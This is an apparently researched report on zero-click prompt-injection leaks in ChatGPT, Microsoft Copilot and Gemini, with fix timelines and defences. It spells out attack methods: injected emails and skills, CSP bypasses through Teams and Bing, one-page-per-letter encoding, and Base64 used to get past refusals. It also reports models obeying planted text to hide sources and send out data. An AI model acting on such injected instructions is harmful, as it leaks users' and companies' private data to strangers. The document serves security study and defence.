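OpenAI's next recorded change followed a separate report in April 2025, in which Tenable showed that a link to ChatGPT could contain a prompt that the site submitted as soon as the victim clicked. OpenAI released a fix to all users by April 30, but Tenable found on May 6 that the problem remained. On July 11, three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI said it had improved the link check and added protection against automatic submission (Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025)). The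 advisory does not specify whether the improvement stopped the Bing links.

It probably did not stop all of them. In November, Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) showed an image leak that used the Bing route on ChatGPT 5, which OpenAI had released in August. Tenable had worked with OpenAI to fix some of its findings, and several others still worked on the new model, but it did not give a status for each one. The Bing links could not be changed to carry new data, so Tenable had put one page for each letter of the alphabet into Bing's results and had ChatGPT load them in the order that spelled out the data.

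In 2025 Rehberger showed that his own bypass, which used windows.net, still worked and could now expose a user's recent chat history as well as the current conversation. He had asked OpenAI about the fix several times over the previous month but received no update (Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*). He did notice that the app's url_safe call was no longer visible to users. Further changes around August 2025 stopped the attacks he had demonstrated, about ten months after he reported them.

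### Checking an address against the public web

In January 2026 OpenAI published a paper and a shorter explanation of a new test for web addresses. The test checks whether the exact address is in an index of the public web, whereas the old one was based largely on whether the site was trustworthy. An OpenAI crawler builds the index without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it automatically. If not, it looks for another source or shows the user a warning.

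The reasoning is that an address already public before a conversation began is unlikely to contain anything from it. The address in Dana's leak ends with her meeting title, so the crawler would almost certainly never have seen it. Renting space on an approved site wouldn't help the attacker, because the address would still be new. OpenAI says it abandoned lists of trusted sites because many such sites forward visitors elsewhere, and because a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

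The table applies the three methods to addresses that an assistant might try to load.

| Address | Bing Chat's CSP (2023) | OpenAI's first link check | OpenAI's index check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's own server, with the meeting title attached | Does not load | Usually does not load | Does not load automatically |
| Space rented on windows.net, with the title attached | Does not load | Loaded until about August 2025 | Does not load automatically |
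| A fixed Bing link that forwards to the stranger's page | Stops at the forwarding step | Loaded | May load if the index contains that exact link |
| One public page for each letter | Does not load | Some loaded | Loads if the index contains the pages |
| A photo on a shop's public website | Does not load | Sometimes loaded | Loads if the index contains it |
| A chart that a developer's tool has just made | Does not load | Sometimes loaded | Probably does not load automatically |

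OpenAI promises only that the index check should prevent an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself." It calls the check one layer of defense, alongside training models to resist injection, monitoring and regular attack exercises. The check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. A planted email could therefore still make Dana's summary false or make her agent misuse another tool.

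An image request also reveals information about the user, even when the image's address is public. In April 2026, Permiso, an identity-security software company, reported that ChatGPT still loaded images from web pages that users asked it to summarize. The image's owner learned the user's IP address, browser type and the time of the request, which could confirm that a particular target had read a particular page. Permiso's images had fixed addresses that carried nothing from the chat, so if OpenAI's crawler had already recorded those addresses, the check worked as designed.

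Permiso's *ChatGPhish* also shows the page adding a fake security alert to the summary. OpenAI first marked the report "Not Reproducible" for lack of detail. It marked a fuller version "Not Applicable" on May 1 and later reclassified it as a duplicate of an earlier report.

### How much can a fixed set of addresses carry?

An attacker can get around the index check by using only public addresses and encoding the data in which ones the assistant loads. For example, the attacker could have a blog with 36 pages that OpenAI's crawler has recorded, and plant text that assigns one page to each letter and digit. The assistant leaks a word by loading the matching pages in order, and the attacker reads the word from the server's log. Rehberger described this idea in 2023. Embrace The Red reports that it still applies and that OpenAI's paper also discusses it.

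With *n* addresses and *k* requests in order, the assistant can send any of *n*^*k* different messages. Thirty-six addresses and six requests allow 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, messages. Sending "budget review" without the space takes 12 requests. A six-digit login code takes six requests and only ten addresses.

The same arithmetic explains why OpenAI's first check was weaker than a pass rate of nine in 36 suggests. Nine working addresses can form 81 ordered pairs, enough to give each of the 36 characters its own. An attacker could still spell out any text made of those characters by sending two requests for each one. "Budget review" would take 24 requests.

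Long texts are much harder to steal. The Bing Chat demonstration sent out a 200-character summary in a single request, but this method would need about 200. The attacker can halve that number by assigning a page to every pair of characters, which takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 pages. Halving it again would take about 1.7 million pages. The index check therefore makes it impractical to steal a contract this way, but an attacker can still steal a password or a code.

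Leaking a few characters can also lead to a larger leak. In one of Rehberger's 2023 plugin tests, the link to the exported conversation ended in an eight-character code, so an attacker who knew the rest of the link would have needed only that code to reach the conversation.

In practice the channel is unreliable. Requests may arrive out of order, and a browser may reuse its saved copy of a page it has already loaded, so the second "e" in "review" might never reach the log. Rehberger suggests building on this weakness by preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. That would make the attack harder but wouldn't stop it, because an attacker could create a separate set of 36 pages for each position in the message. The 12 letters of "Budget review" would then require 432 pages, and the log would show their order without the agent visiting any page twice.

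Limiting the number of requests would reduce the leak more. Rehberger proposed in 2023 that ChatGPT display only one image per answer, or a few at most. With a single request to one of 36 pages, an attacker can distinguish only 36 possibilities, but that is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's mail mentions a planned merger.

### Would an early fix have been cheap?

The case against OpenAI's first decision is that other companies fixed the same kind of leak with little trouble. Microsoft took at most 68 days and Anthropic took 14. A basic CSP is only a short line of text that a server sends with each page. OpenAI left the leak open for more than eight months, then spent at least two more years improving its response.

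Microsoft's fix would have disrupted ChatGPT more than Bing Chat, so the comparison supports an early fix less than it appears to. Bing Chat needed images mainly from Bing, so Microsoft could block every other site and lose little. ChatGPT displayed images from outside developers' sites, first through plugins and later through custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a particular purpose. Allowing images only from OpenAI's own hosts would have blocked them.

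When OpenAI introduced its check, developers immediately noticed that images which had worked since custom GPTs launched no longer appeared, and they reported this in December 2023 in the forum thread *Image Renderings in custom GPT's*. One developer found that an image would not load if its address appeared only in an uploaded file and not in an earlier prompt, and complained that the restriction hindered creativity. A reply in that thread, *How I Solved the GPT Image Display Glitch*, apparently from OpenAI's staff, said they had resolved a few issues but that addresses the model composed itself, which are also the ones an attacker needs, still did not work well.

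The stricter check caused a similar problem. In *Did something change?*, posted around the release of GPT-5.2, a developer described a tool that returned the public address of a picture. ChatGPT had previously displayed such pictures, but url_safe now rejected them. The same address still worked when the developer pasted it into the chat. An index check would be expected to reject a picture made a moment ago, because no crawler could have recorded it yet. These threads show that some products broke, but not how many people used them.

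Anthropic's button would have avoided most of this loss. Users could still have opened any picture with one click, and data would have leaked only if they clicked. Some would have clicked without thinking, as OpenAI later warned about its own alerts. Rehberger considered Anthropic's fix imperfect, but he found that it stopped the automatic leak, which was the most dangerous part.

A temporary fix was therefore easy in April 2023, and OpenAI could reasonably have adopted one while it worked on something better. It would also have been easier then than later, because each new feature, from plugins and browsing to custom GPTs, gave developers more images to lose. Embrace The Red points out that each feature also increased the risk. It was harder to let images from any public site load automatically without leaking data. OpenAI needed its own index of the web for that, and even the index leaves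 a way to send a few characters.

OpenAI now offers an option closer to the blunt fix. Lockdown Mode, which began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026, stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web and limits browsing to saved copies of pages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing in this mode sends no live requests outside the company's network, so even a stranger who set up a public page for each letter would see no visits in their log. The mode also turns off the agent and the "deep research" feature, and OpenAI says most users don't need it.

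Willison (2026) welcomed OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the loss of features was worthwhile for people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle. Even for them, the mode does not guarantee that data cannot leak, because data may still get out through connected apps.

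## Why was EchoLeak rated critical, and why did Microsoft need months to fix it?

Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical because one email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out an employee's confidential data, even if the employee never opened the email. Microsoft took three to five months to fix the flaw. The company that found it blames the delay partly on Microsoft's staff being unfamiliar with the attack. Microsoft's first fix was also incomplete.

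That company was Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot.

### How one email got past four safeguards

Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the employee's mail, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Outsiders cannot use a company's Copilot, but they can send an employee an email that this search may pick up. Microsoft had added several safeguards to stop such an email from causing a leak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim got past them.

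The email first had to pass a classifier, a program Microsoft had trained to recognize injected instructions and keep them from the model. Aim addressed the instructions to the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI, so the email read like ordinary office mail and the classifier let it through. Ravia says there are too few good collections of real injections to train such a classifier properly, because attackers can choose from so many topics, tones and languages.

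The attacker then had to get the data out of Copilot. Copilot's software removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it recognized only the common Markdown form, which puts the address right after the link's text. It missed the form that puts the address elsewhere in the message and points to it with a label, so an attacker could steal data if the employee clicked the link. With an image written the same way, the employee didn't have to click anything.

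The browser still blocked the image, because the attacker's server was not on the list of hosts allowed by Copilot's CSP. The list that Ravia reproduces has 29 distinct entries, compared with the four hosts that Rehberger found for Bing Chat. Aim searched the listed Microsoft services for one that would fetch another web address on request. SharePoint, which companies use to share documents, had such a feature, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The chat service Teams had one that needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the CSP allowed, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server using an address that contained the data.

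Copilot normally cites its sources, which could have led the employee back to the email. The email included an instruction never to mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

| Safeguard | What got past it | Where the weakness lay |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Instructions worded for a human reader | In the classifier, itself a trained model |
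| Link removal | A less common way of writing links and images | In ordinary filtering software |
| CSP | An approved Teams service that fetched outside addresses | In an ordinary web service |
| Source citation | A request to leave the email out | In the language model, which obeyed |

Both of the ordinary flaws are types that web programmers have known about for years. Security researchers call the Teams flaw server-side request forgery, which means getting someone else's server to fetch an address of the attacker's choice. But neither flaw would have given a stranger the company's data without the model. In the email, the attacker asked for the most sensitive information available rather than a specific file, and the model selected it, so the attacker did not need to know what data the company had.

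The attack could reach anything in the model's input at that moment, including the chat history and any mail or files that Copilot had just retrieved. That is less than the entire mailbox, but it probably includes whatever the employee is working on. Ravia says that, to Aim's knowledge, no setting a company's administrators could change would have prevented the theft.

### What "zero-click" means when the victim has to ask a question

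According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot about something that the attacker's email mentioned, so an employee who never used Copilot was safe. Reddy and Gujral likewise assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. Goldman is less precise, describing Copilot as scanning the employee's mail in the background, which makes it sound as if EchoLeak needed no action from the employee.

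Aim therefore wanted the email to turn up in as many searches as possible. Search systems of this kind often represent each passage as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email on one subject would match few questions, so Aim wrote a long one with headings on subjects such as employee onboarding and leaves of absence, and repeated the instructions under each. If Copilot's search split the email into passages, each one could match a different question.

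Ravia calls this "RAG spraying," after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for adding search results to a model's input. Aim had also considered varying the copies by swapping or adding characters. In a test with one of OpenAI's models, this lowered the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7, on a scale where identical texts score 1. But Aim did not know which model Copilot's search used, so it could not tell which alterations would work and used the headings instead. Even if only 2 percent of an employee's questions retrieved the email, it would have about a 64 percent chance of appearing at least once in 50 questions.

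"Zero-click" is still a fair name, since asking Copilot a question is normal use. Aim cofounder Adir Gruss's comparison of EchoLeak to zero-click attacks on phones is less apt, because those can take over a phone that nobody is touching. The difference is small for a company trying to protect itself, because it can train employees not to click on strange links but can't realistically tell them to stop asking Copilot routine questions, such as how many vacation days they have.

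### Does "LLM scope violation" describe anything new?

Aim classed EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection but argued that defenders need a narrower term, "LLM scope violation." Ravia defined this as instructions from an untrusted source making a model use trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the instructions came in an email from outside the company and made the model use the company's own data.

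Ravia defends the new term by comparing it to "stack overflow", the name for one type of buffer overflow. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Once programmers had a name for the stack type, they could develop a specific defense against it, a marker value in memory that changes when an overflow occurs. Ravia hopes that naming scope violations will lead to equally specific defenses.

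The term "scope violation" distinguishes indirect prompt injections that touch private data from those that don't. A planted email that makes Dana's assistant write a limerick is an indirect injection but not a scope violation, while the email that leaks her meeting title is both. But the term adds little as a description of an attack. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products, and his "lethal trifecta" already included the combination of private data and an attacker's text.

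The term is more useful for designing defenses. Microsoft's classifier looked for suspicious wording and missed an email that resembled an HR guide. A system that recorded where each passage came from could stop an outside email from determining which internal data went into an answer, however the email was worded. Reddy and Gujral recommend controls of this kind, including marking outside text and instructing the model never to obey it. Marking alone would not be reliable, because in Ye and colleagues' experiments the style of a text easily outweighed its label.

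Consent is the difficult part of the definition. Suppose Dana asks Copilot to find the contract that a supplier mentions in an email. Copilot must then search the company's files because of words in an outside email, which is what Dana wants. To distinguish her request from a theft, the system has to determine what she meant to allow. The defense against stack overflows only has to check whether a value has changed.

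A rule that outside text may never influence an address to which the application sends data would be easier to enforce. But that rule concerns how data leaves the application, which Copilot's link filter and CSP were already meant to control. Aim also has a commercial interest in the term "scope violation", since it sells a product that it says detects such violations.

### The five months, and who had reason to complain

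Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to Gruss, Microsoft attempted a fix in April, but further security problems around the flaw emerged in May. Reddy and Gujral also date the final server-side fix to May. On June 11, Microsoft published its advisory and Aim published its research.

Goldman writes that Microsoft took five months to address the flaw, which Gruss called "on the (very) high side" for something like this. That period ends at publication, but if Reddy and Gujral have the right month for the fix, the repair took between 90 and 150 days, depending on the exact dates. Even 90 days is longer than Microsoft spent on Bing Chat's image leak in 2023, which took at most 68 days.

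Gruss also said the fix was delayed because the vulnerability was so new that Aim's contacts needed time to bring in the right teams at Microsoft and explain both the flaw and the possible defenses. He recalled Microsoft staff calling the finding "super groundbreaking."

The need to coordinate several teams explains the delay more convincingly than the attack's novelty does. Aim had reported several chains, with weaknesses in Copilot, SharePoint and Teams. Fixing Teams alone would have left the SharePoint route open, and anyone who found another way to put an image in an answer could still have used both services if Microsoft had fixed only the link filter. Aim's combination of bypasses was new, which explains part of the delay, but Microsoft had received reports of data leaking through images since April 2023 and had built the classifier, the link filter and the CSP to stop attacks like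 this one.

Microsoft could still have removed images from Copilot's answers while its engineers worked on the rest of the fix. Employees would have lost some charts and pictures for a few months, and an attacker would again have needed an employee to click a link. Goldman does not describe what the April fix changed, so it may have included a temporary measure like this.

Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the problem before it affected any customers. Aim made the slightly weaker claim that it was not aware of any affected customers, though it also passed on Microsoft's assurance. Microsoft was better able to check, because the stolen data would have passed through Teams or SharePoint, and its staff could have searched the records of outgoing requests. Microsoft did not say in its statement whether they did. If nobody used the flaw, the delay did not harm customers, but Microsoft could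 not have known in January that nobody would. Aim reduced the risk by publishing nothing until the fix was complete.

### What Microsoft repaired next, and what stayed possible

Varonis, the data-security company behind the memory-poisoning example from August 2026, had already found two other attacks on Copilot. It called the earlier one Reprompt. Copilot Personal, the consumer version, accepted a prompt inside a link and ran it as soon as the page opened (Taler, 2026). A user had to click only once, on a link to a genuine Microsoft address, for Copilot to treat the attacker's text as the user's own request. Tenable had reported the same weakness in ChatGPT in April 2025.

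Reprompt began stealing data as soon as the victim clicked, without the victim having to ask a question. EchoLeak needed no click, but the attacker had to wait for the victim to ask the right question.

To prevent leaks, Copilot Personal could remove private data from a web address before fetching it. But it did this only for the first request, perhaps to save time, so Varonis told Copilot to perform every action twice. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase on the first attempt and sent it on the second. The attacker's server could then reply with more questions, each based on the previous answer. This continued even after the victim closed the tab.

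Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The fix took between four and six months, no faster than the one for EchoLeak. Microsoft's security staff already had months of experience with a serious Copilot leak by then, so the novelty of such leaks is a weaker explanation for how long the fixes took. However, Reprompt affected a different product, and a different team may have handled the repair.

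Microsoft's business customers were safe from Reprompt, but part of the method worked on them too. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes a second attack, on Microsoft 365 Copilot's Enterprise Search, which looks through a company's mail, meetings and files. It combined three weaknesses:

1. Enterprise Search, like Copilot Personal, ran a prompt contained in a link. The prompt told Copilot to find an email and put its subject line in the address of an image.
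2. Microsoft turned any web code in an answer into plain text, so that the browser would display the code and not load the image. It did so only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displays an answer as it arrives, so it had already requested the image.
3. The CSP allowed images from Bing, which has a feature that searches for pictures similar to one at a given address. Bing fetched the picture from the attacker's server and delivered the subject line in the process.

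Subject lines can be valuable because some services put login codes in them. Taler's division between the old and new parts of the attack matches the one in EchoLeak. The display-timing flaw and the Bing fetch are types of flaw that programmers have known for years, while the prompt in the link is specific to AI. The attack needed all three, so fixing any one would have stopped it.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the company's public record of SearchLeak, is dated June 4 and describes the flaw as command injection. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. Varonis's findings became public on June 15, as The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported. Bing was already on the CSP list that Aim had published a year earlier, so Microsoft's fix for the Teams route had left a similar route open.

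### The Copilot Cowork leak

Copilot Cowork is an agent that can read an employee's files and send messages. Microsoft's documentation says Cowork asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. But *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026 by PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for security risks, found that Cowork did not ask for approval when the recipient was the employee it was working for. The employee could not change this setting.

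PromptArmor planted five lines in an 81-line "skill," a file of instructions that users can download and give to the Cowork agent. When the employee asked for a summary of the week's work, Cowork collected download links that open a file for anyone who has them. It then sent the employee a Teams message with images whose addresses contained those links. Opening the message sent the links to the attacker. The attack worked in all five trials.

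The exception lets data leave the company because Teams and Outlook load images from outside websites, even in messages to oneself. Microsoft could prevent this by requiring approval for these messages too, or by blocking outside images in anything an agent writes. PromptArmor suggests that administrators can meanwhile block downloads of sensitive files, but then employees cannot download, print or sync them either.

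PromptArmor said it published the leak because the risk came from the system's design rather than a specific bug. Its article mentions no classification, severity rating or fix from Microsoft, so the leak has no known repair date to compare with the others.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a separate flaw in Cowork that let code bypass the sandbox, a closed environment where the agent runs code without internet access. A file-copying service outside the sandbox fetched any web address that code inside gave it. A malicious script could therefore receive commands from an attacker and send back mail and files, even after the employee pressed the stop button. PromptArmor reported the flaw on June 24, 2026. Microsoft asked for more information a month later and confirmed on August 19, 56 days after the report, that it had dealt with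 the flaw.

### EchoLeak's finders return

Cato Networks, a network-security company, bought Aim in September 2025. In December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented the three further zero-click attacks that Cato's researchers had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each began with an email that Copilot retrieved when the employee made an ordinary request, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains. The data left by a different route in each:

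- Copilot put the data in an image address, and Bing fetched the image.
- Copilot saved an office document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background software later followed the link.
- Copilot ran code that got around the network restrictions on its sandbox and sent the data directly.

Cato sent Microsoft these findings between July 29 and August 20, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft fixed the code route within 50 days, on September 17. It fixed the document route on November 11 and the Bing route on November 15, roughly three months after Cato reported them. Cato knows of no real attacks that used any of these routes.

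The Bing route is the most awkward for Microsoft because Cato reported it within eleven weeks of the SearchLeak advisory. Faisal does not say whether it used the same Bing feature. If it did, the SearchLeak fix still let data out through that feature and probably repaired only the link or the display timing. If it used a different feature, Microsoft had blocked one route through Bing but missed another.

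| Attack | How the instructions got in | How the data got out | Report and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image fetched by Teams or SharePoint | January to May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Prompt in a link | Copilot's own web requests | August 2025 to January 2026 |
| Cowork messages | Downloaded skill | Image in a message to the employee | Public in May 2026, no fix stated |
| SearchLeak | Prompt in a link | Image fetched by Bing | Advisory in June 2026 |
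| Cowork sandbox | Script in a downloaded skill | File-copying service | June 24 to August 19, 2026 |
| ReLeak | Email | Bing, a saved document or code | July and August to September and November 2026 |

### Do these patches treat only the symptoms?

Gruss, like David C, thinks the underlying fault is that the model takes in instructions and data together. On this view, a patch that blocks one way of leaking data leaves the attacker in control of the model and free to look for another. ReLeak supports this view, because Copilot could display images, save documents and run code, and each ability provided a way to leak data. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made."

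An attacker needs only one way to get data out that nobody at Microsoft has noticed, so the problem grows as Microsoft adds features. Suppose that each feature has an independent 5 percent chance of containing one. The chance that at least one feature does is about 40 percent with ten features and about 64 percent with twenty.

The later reports show that routes similar to those Microsoft had repaired remained elsewhere, but none shows a completed repair failing. They don't support The Next Web's stronger claim that each attack from EchoLeak to SearchLeak bypassed protections the previous fix should have established. Reprompt affected a consumer product that never had EchoLeak's flaw, and SearchLeak used Bing where EchoLeak had used Teams.

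Willison gives the best argument for closing exits anyway. He says that "99% is a failing grade" in security, and training a model or filtering its input can only raise the percentage of attacks blocked. He considers the exit generally the easiest of the trifecta's three conditions to remove.

EchoLeak supports this. Aim bypassed the classifier just by rewording an email. To bypass the CSP, it had to search Microsoft's services for one with the right flaw, and once Microsoft had fixed that service, no rewording could bring the flaw back. Microsoft could not have fixed the underlying fault instead, because no such fix exists. Gruss himself says that a full solution needs either improvised controls or a new design, and that researchers are still working on models that better distinguish instructions from data.

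Closing exits is therefore sound engineering, but Microsoft seems to have closed them one at a time even though many were of the same kind. Teams, SharePoint, Bing and Cowork's file-copying service would all fetch an address on someone else's behalf, and the software that followed links in saved documents did something similar. Neither a sandbox nor a CSP affects requests that Microsoft's own servers make, so Taler advises companies to check every approved site for services that fetch user-supplied addresses.

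Other companies have made comparable mistakes. Willison describes a leak in the email product Superhuman, whose CSP allowed images from a Google address where anyone could set up a form to collect data. Salesforce, a business-software company, had left an expired domain in its CSP, and researchers bought the domain. Salesforce corrected its CSP, then added a mechanism to stop its agent from producing links to any untrusted domain. That mechanism also protects against mistakes nobody has found yet. A review of all 29 entries on Copilot's list in 2025 might likewise have caught the problem with Bing.

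## How did OpenAI and Google handle zero-click attacks on their assistants?

OpenAI and Google fixed the main zero-click leaks that researchers reported to them in 2025, mostly within two to six months. OpenAI blocked specific ways of sending data out, and a security company got around one of its fixes within two months. Google also changed what Gemini could do without asking the user, and it generally kept researchers better informed than OpenAI did.

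### Leaks that leave from the vendor's own servers

An assistant that browses the web can send data out without involving the user's browser. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes such an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading web pages and then writes a report. Users can also let it read their email. Radware sent a test mailbox an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for research on the day's mail, Deep Research found an employee's name and address in another message, added them to a URL on the attacker's server, and opened it from OpenAI's computers.

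The victim's company had no way to see the leak. It could inspect traffic from employees' laptops and set rules for their browsers, but the request went straight from OpenAI to the attacker. The employee saw nothing, because Deep Research did not display the page it had opened. In Dana's case, her employer might have found the stranger's server in its own network logs, but with ShadowLeak, only OpenAI could have kept such a record.

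Radware also found no equivalent of url_safe, which checked images before a browser loaded them, for the addresses that OpenAI's agent opened. The agent could therefore send the same data to any address.

At first, the model refused a plain request to send personal data and then a disguised one, and it searched for the unfamiliar address instead of opening it. Later versions of the attack sometimes got it to open the address, but without the data. The attack became reliable when the email included an instruction to encode the data first, supposedly for security. The encoding was Base64, which rewrites text as letters, digits and a few symbols, and anyone can reverse it. For example, "Budget review" becomes "QnVkZ2V0IHJldmlldw==". Radware thinks this worked because the software that carried out the request received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports that the attack succeeded in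 every repeated test but doesn't give the number of tests.

Radware (2025) said in its press release that ShadowLeak needed no clicks or prompts. By the company's own technical account, the attack did need a prompt, because the attacker waits for the user to start Deep Research. ShadowLeak was zero-click in the same sense as EchoLeak.

Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025 through Bugcrowd, which passed it to OpenAI the next day. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged the vulnerability and marked it resolved on September 3, 77 days after the report. Radware published its findings on September 18. OpenAI's silence did not leave users worse off, but this fix needed outside testing, and researchers who hear nothing have to keep rerunning an attack to find out whether it has been fixed.

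### Prepared addresses and the second repair

OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from changing web addresses. ChatGPT could open an address exactly as it found it but could not add anything to it, even when told to. Radware reported a way around this rule on September 26, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the planted email used the method Rehberger had described in 2023, with a prepared address for each letter and digit.

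The method was easier to use against OpenAI's new rule than it would be against the later web index, because the rule did not require the attacker's pages to be public beforehand. Radware prepared a separate set of addresses for each position to keep the characters in order.

In another version, the email made ChatGPT send addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same instructions to those people, so one successful email could spread the attack through a company.

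Bugcrowd asked for more details within two hours and had reproduced the attack by September 30. It contacted OpenAI again on October 28, after Radware asked about progress. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, 81 days after the report. Bugcrowd had confirmed the flaw 77 days before the fix, so reproducing the attack explains almost none of the delay. Radware (2026) announced ZombieAgent on January 8.

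Radware does not describe the December fix. On January 28, OpenAI described the index check, which lets an agent open an address automatically only if a crawler has already recorded it on the public web. This would block newly created addresses, but OpenAI did not mention ZombieAgent or say when the check began, so the check may or may not be the December fix. OpenAI did not announce a special rule for links in emails, which must pass the same test as any other address before an agent can open them automatically.

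Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that, as he understands it, ChatGPT makes an exception for web addresses in the user's own messages and treats them as safe for the rest of the chat. This sensibly distinguishes what Dana asks for from what a stranger sends her. It could fail if she pastes a stranger's whole email into the chat, since the links would then be in her message.

Google's protections for Gemini had a similar gap. By April 2025, Google had restricted leaks through images and ordinary links, but Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes how planted text could still make Gemini open a web address containing the user's location and saved information. Tenable reported this on April 16. Google confirmed receipt the next day and classified the problem as an "Abuse Risk."

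Google rated the flaw's severity S2 on June 5, awarded a bounty on June 12 and said on June 18, 63 days after the report, that it had fixed the flaw. Tenable, which rated the flaw High, tested the fix the next day and could no longer reproduce the leak. Tenable had asked for updates three times, and Google had replied within two days each time, though two of the replies said only that there was no news. A few months earlier, OpenAI had given no substantive answer to Tenable's six requests about url_safe.

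### Shared files and an exit that was already known

Other zero-click attacks entered assistants in new ways but sent the data out through an ordinary image. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* targeted ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as Google Drive. Tiny white text in a document made ChatGPT search the user's Drive for API keys (passwords that programs use) and put them in an image address.

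OpenAI's url_safe check stopped the first version of the attack. Zenity Labs, the research team of an AI security company, then moved the image to Microsoft's Azure storage service, windows.net, and the image loaded. Rehberger had told OpenAI in October 2024 that data could leak through windows.net, but the flaw had not been fixed. Connectors made it more useful to attackers, who could now reach the victim's files as well as the conversation.

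Accounts differ on how much the victim had to do. In Zenity Labs' write-up, the user uploads the document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary. The Decoder, a technology news site, says the document only had to appear in the user's Drive, and then even a question about a recent meeting could trigger the attack. Only the second version is clearly zero-click, because in the first the user has to choose to upload the file, although uploading a stranger's file is common.

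According to The Decoder, Zenity notified OpenAI early and OpenAI quickly patched the specific flaws. TechSpot also reports that OpenAI introduced mitigations. Zenity's write-up has no dates for the report or the fix, so the speed of the fix is hard to check. Andy Wen, a senior director of security at Google Workspace, said the attack was not specific to Google's platform. That seems fair, since Drive only stored the document and ChatGPT followed the instructions in it.

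Google also had an image leak in Gemini Enterprise, an assistant that searches a company's mail, calendars and documents. The security company Noma found it in June 2025 and named it GeminiJack. An attacker hid instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. When an employee ran a related search, Gemini also searched for whatever the attacker had asked for and put the results in an image address.

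Tenable's April report shows that Google had already restricted this route for sending data out of Gemini, so the protection was either missing from Gemini Enterprise or did not work there. Rehberger considers this kind of gap the last real-world risk for OpenAI's index check too, because a company can build a good defense that not all of its developers know about or use (Embrace The Red).

Noma reported GeminiJack to Google the day it found the flaw, but Google did not confirm receipt until August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* says Google fixed the flaw no later than November. Noma published its findings on December 8.

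Google's repair went further than blocking images. Gemini Enterprise had shared language-model workflows with Vertex AI Search, a service for building search tools. Google separated the two products and changed how both work with the systems that index and retrieve documents (Infosecurity Magazine).

According to Noma's blog post, the fix addresses the core confusion between instructions and content. But Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know what Google had changed. Noma can therefore confirm that its own attack no longer works, but it has little basis for saying that Google solved the underlying problem. Separating the products does reduce how many of them one planted document can affect, but Gemini Enterprise still has to read documents that outsiders have written.

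### Calendar invitations that controlled a house

Researchers at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach ran the broadest test of Gemini. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked their own accounts on Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. They usually put their instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, or sometimes the subject line of an email. The user then asked Gemini about upcoming events or recent mail.

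Google had tried to limit what such text could do. A central model assigns tasks to specialized agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices, and those agents cannot start each other. But the calendar agent returned the invitation's title to the central model, which can start any of them. The planted text was an instruction to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then act, so the harmful action came one turn after Gemini read the invitation.

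The researchers used this method to turn on a boiler and open a window. On Android phones, Gemini could also open other apps. It joined a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, and it opened a browser address containing the titles of six meetings. That data left from the user's phone, not Google's servers.

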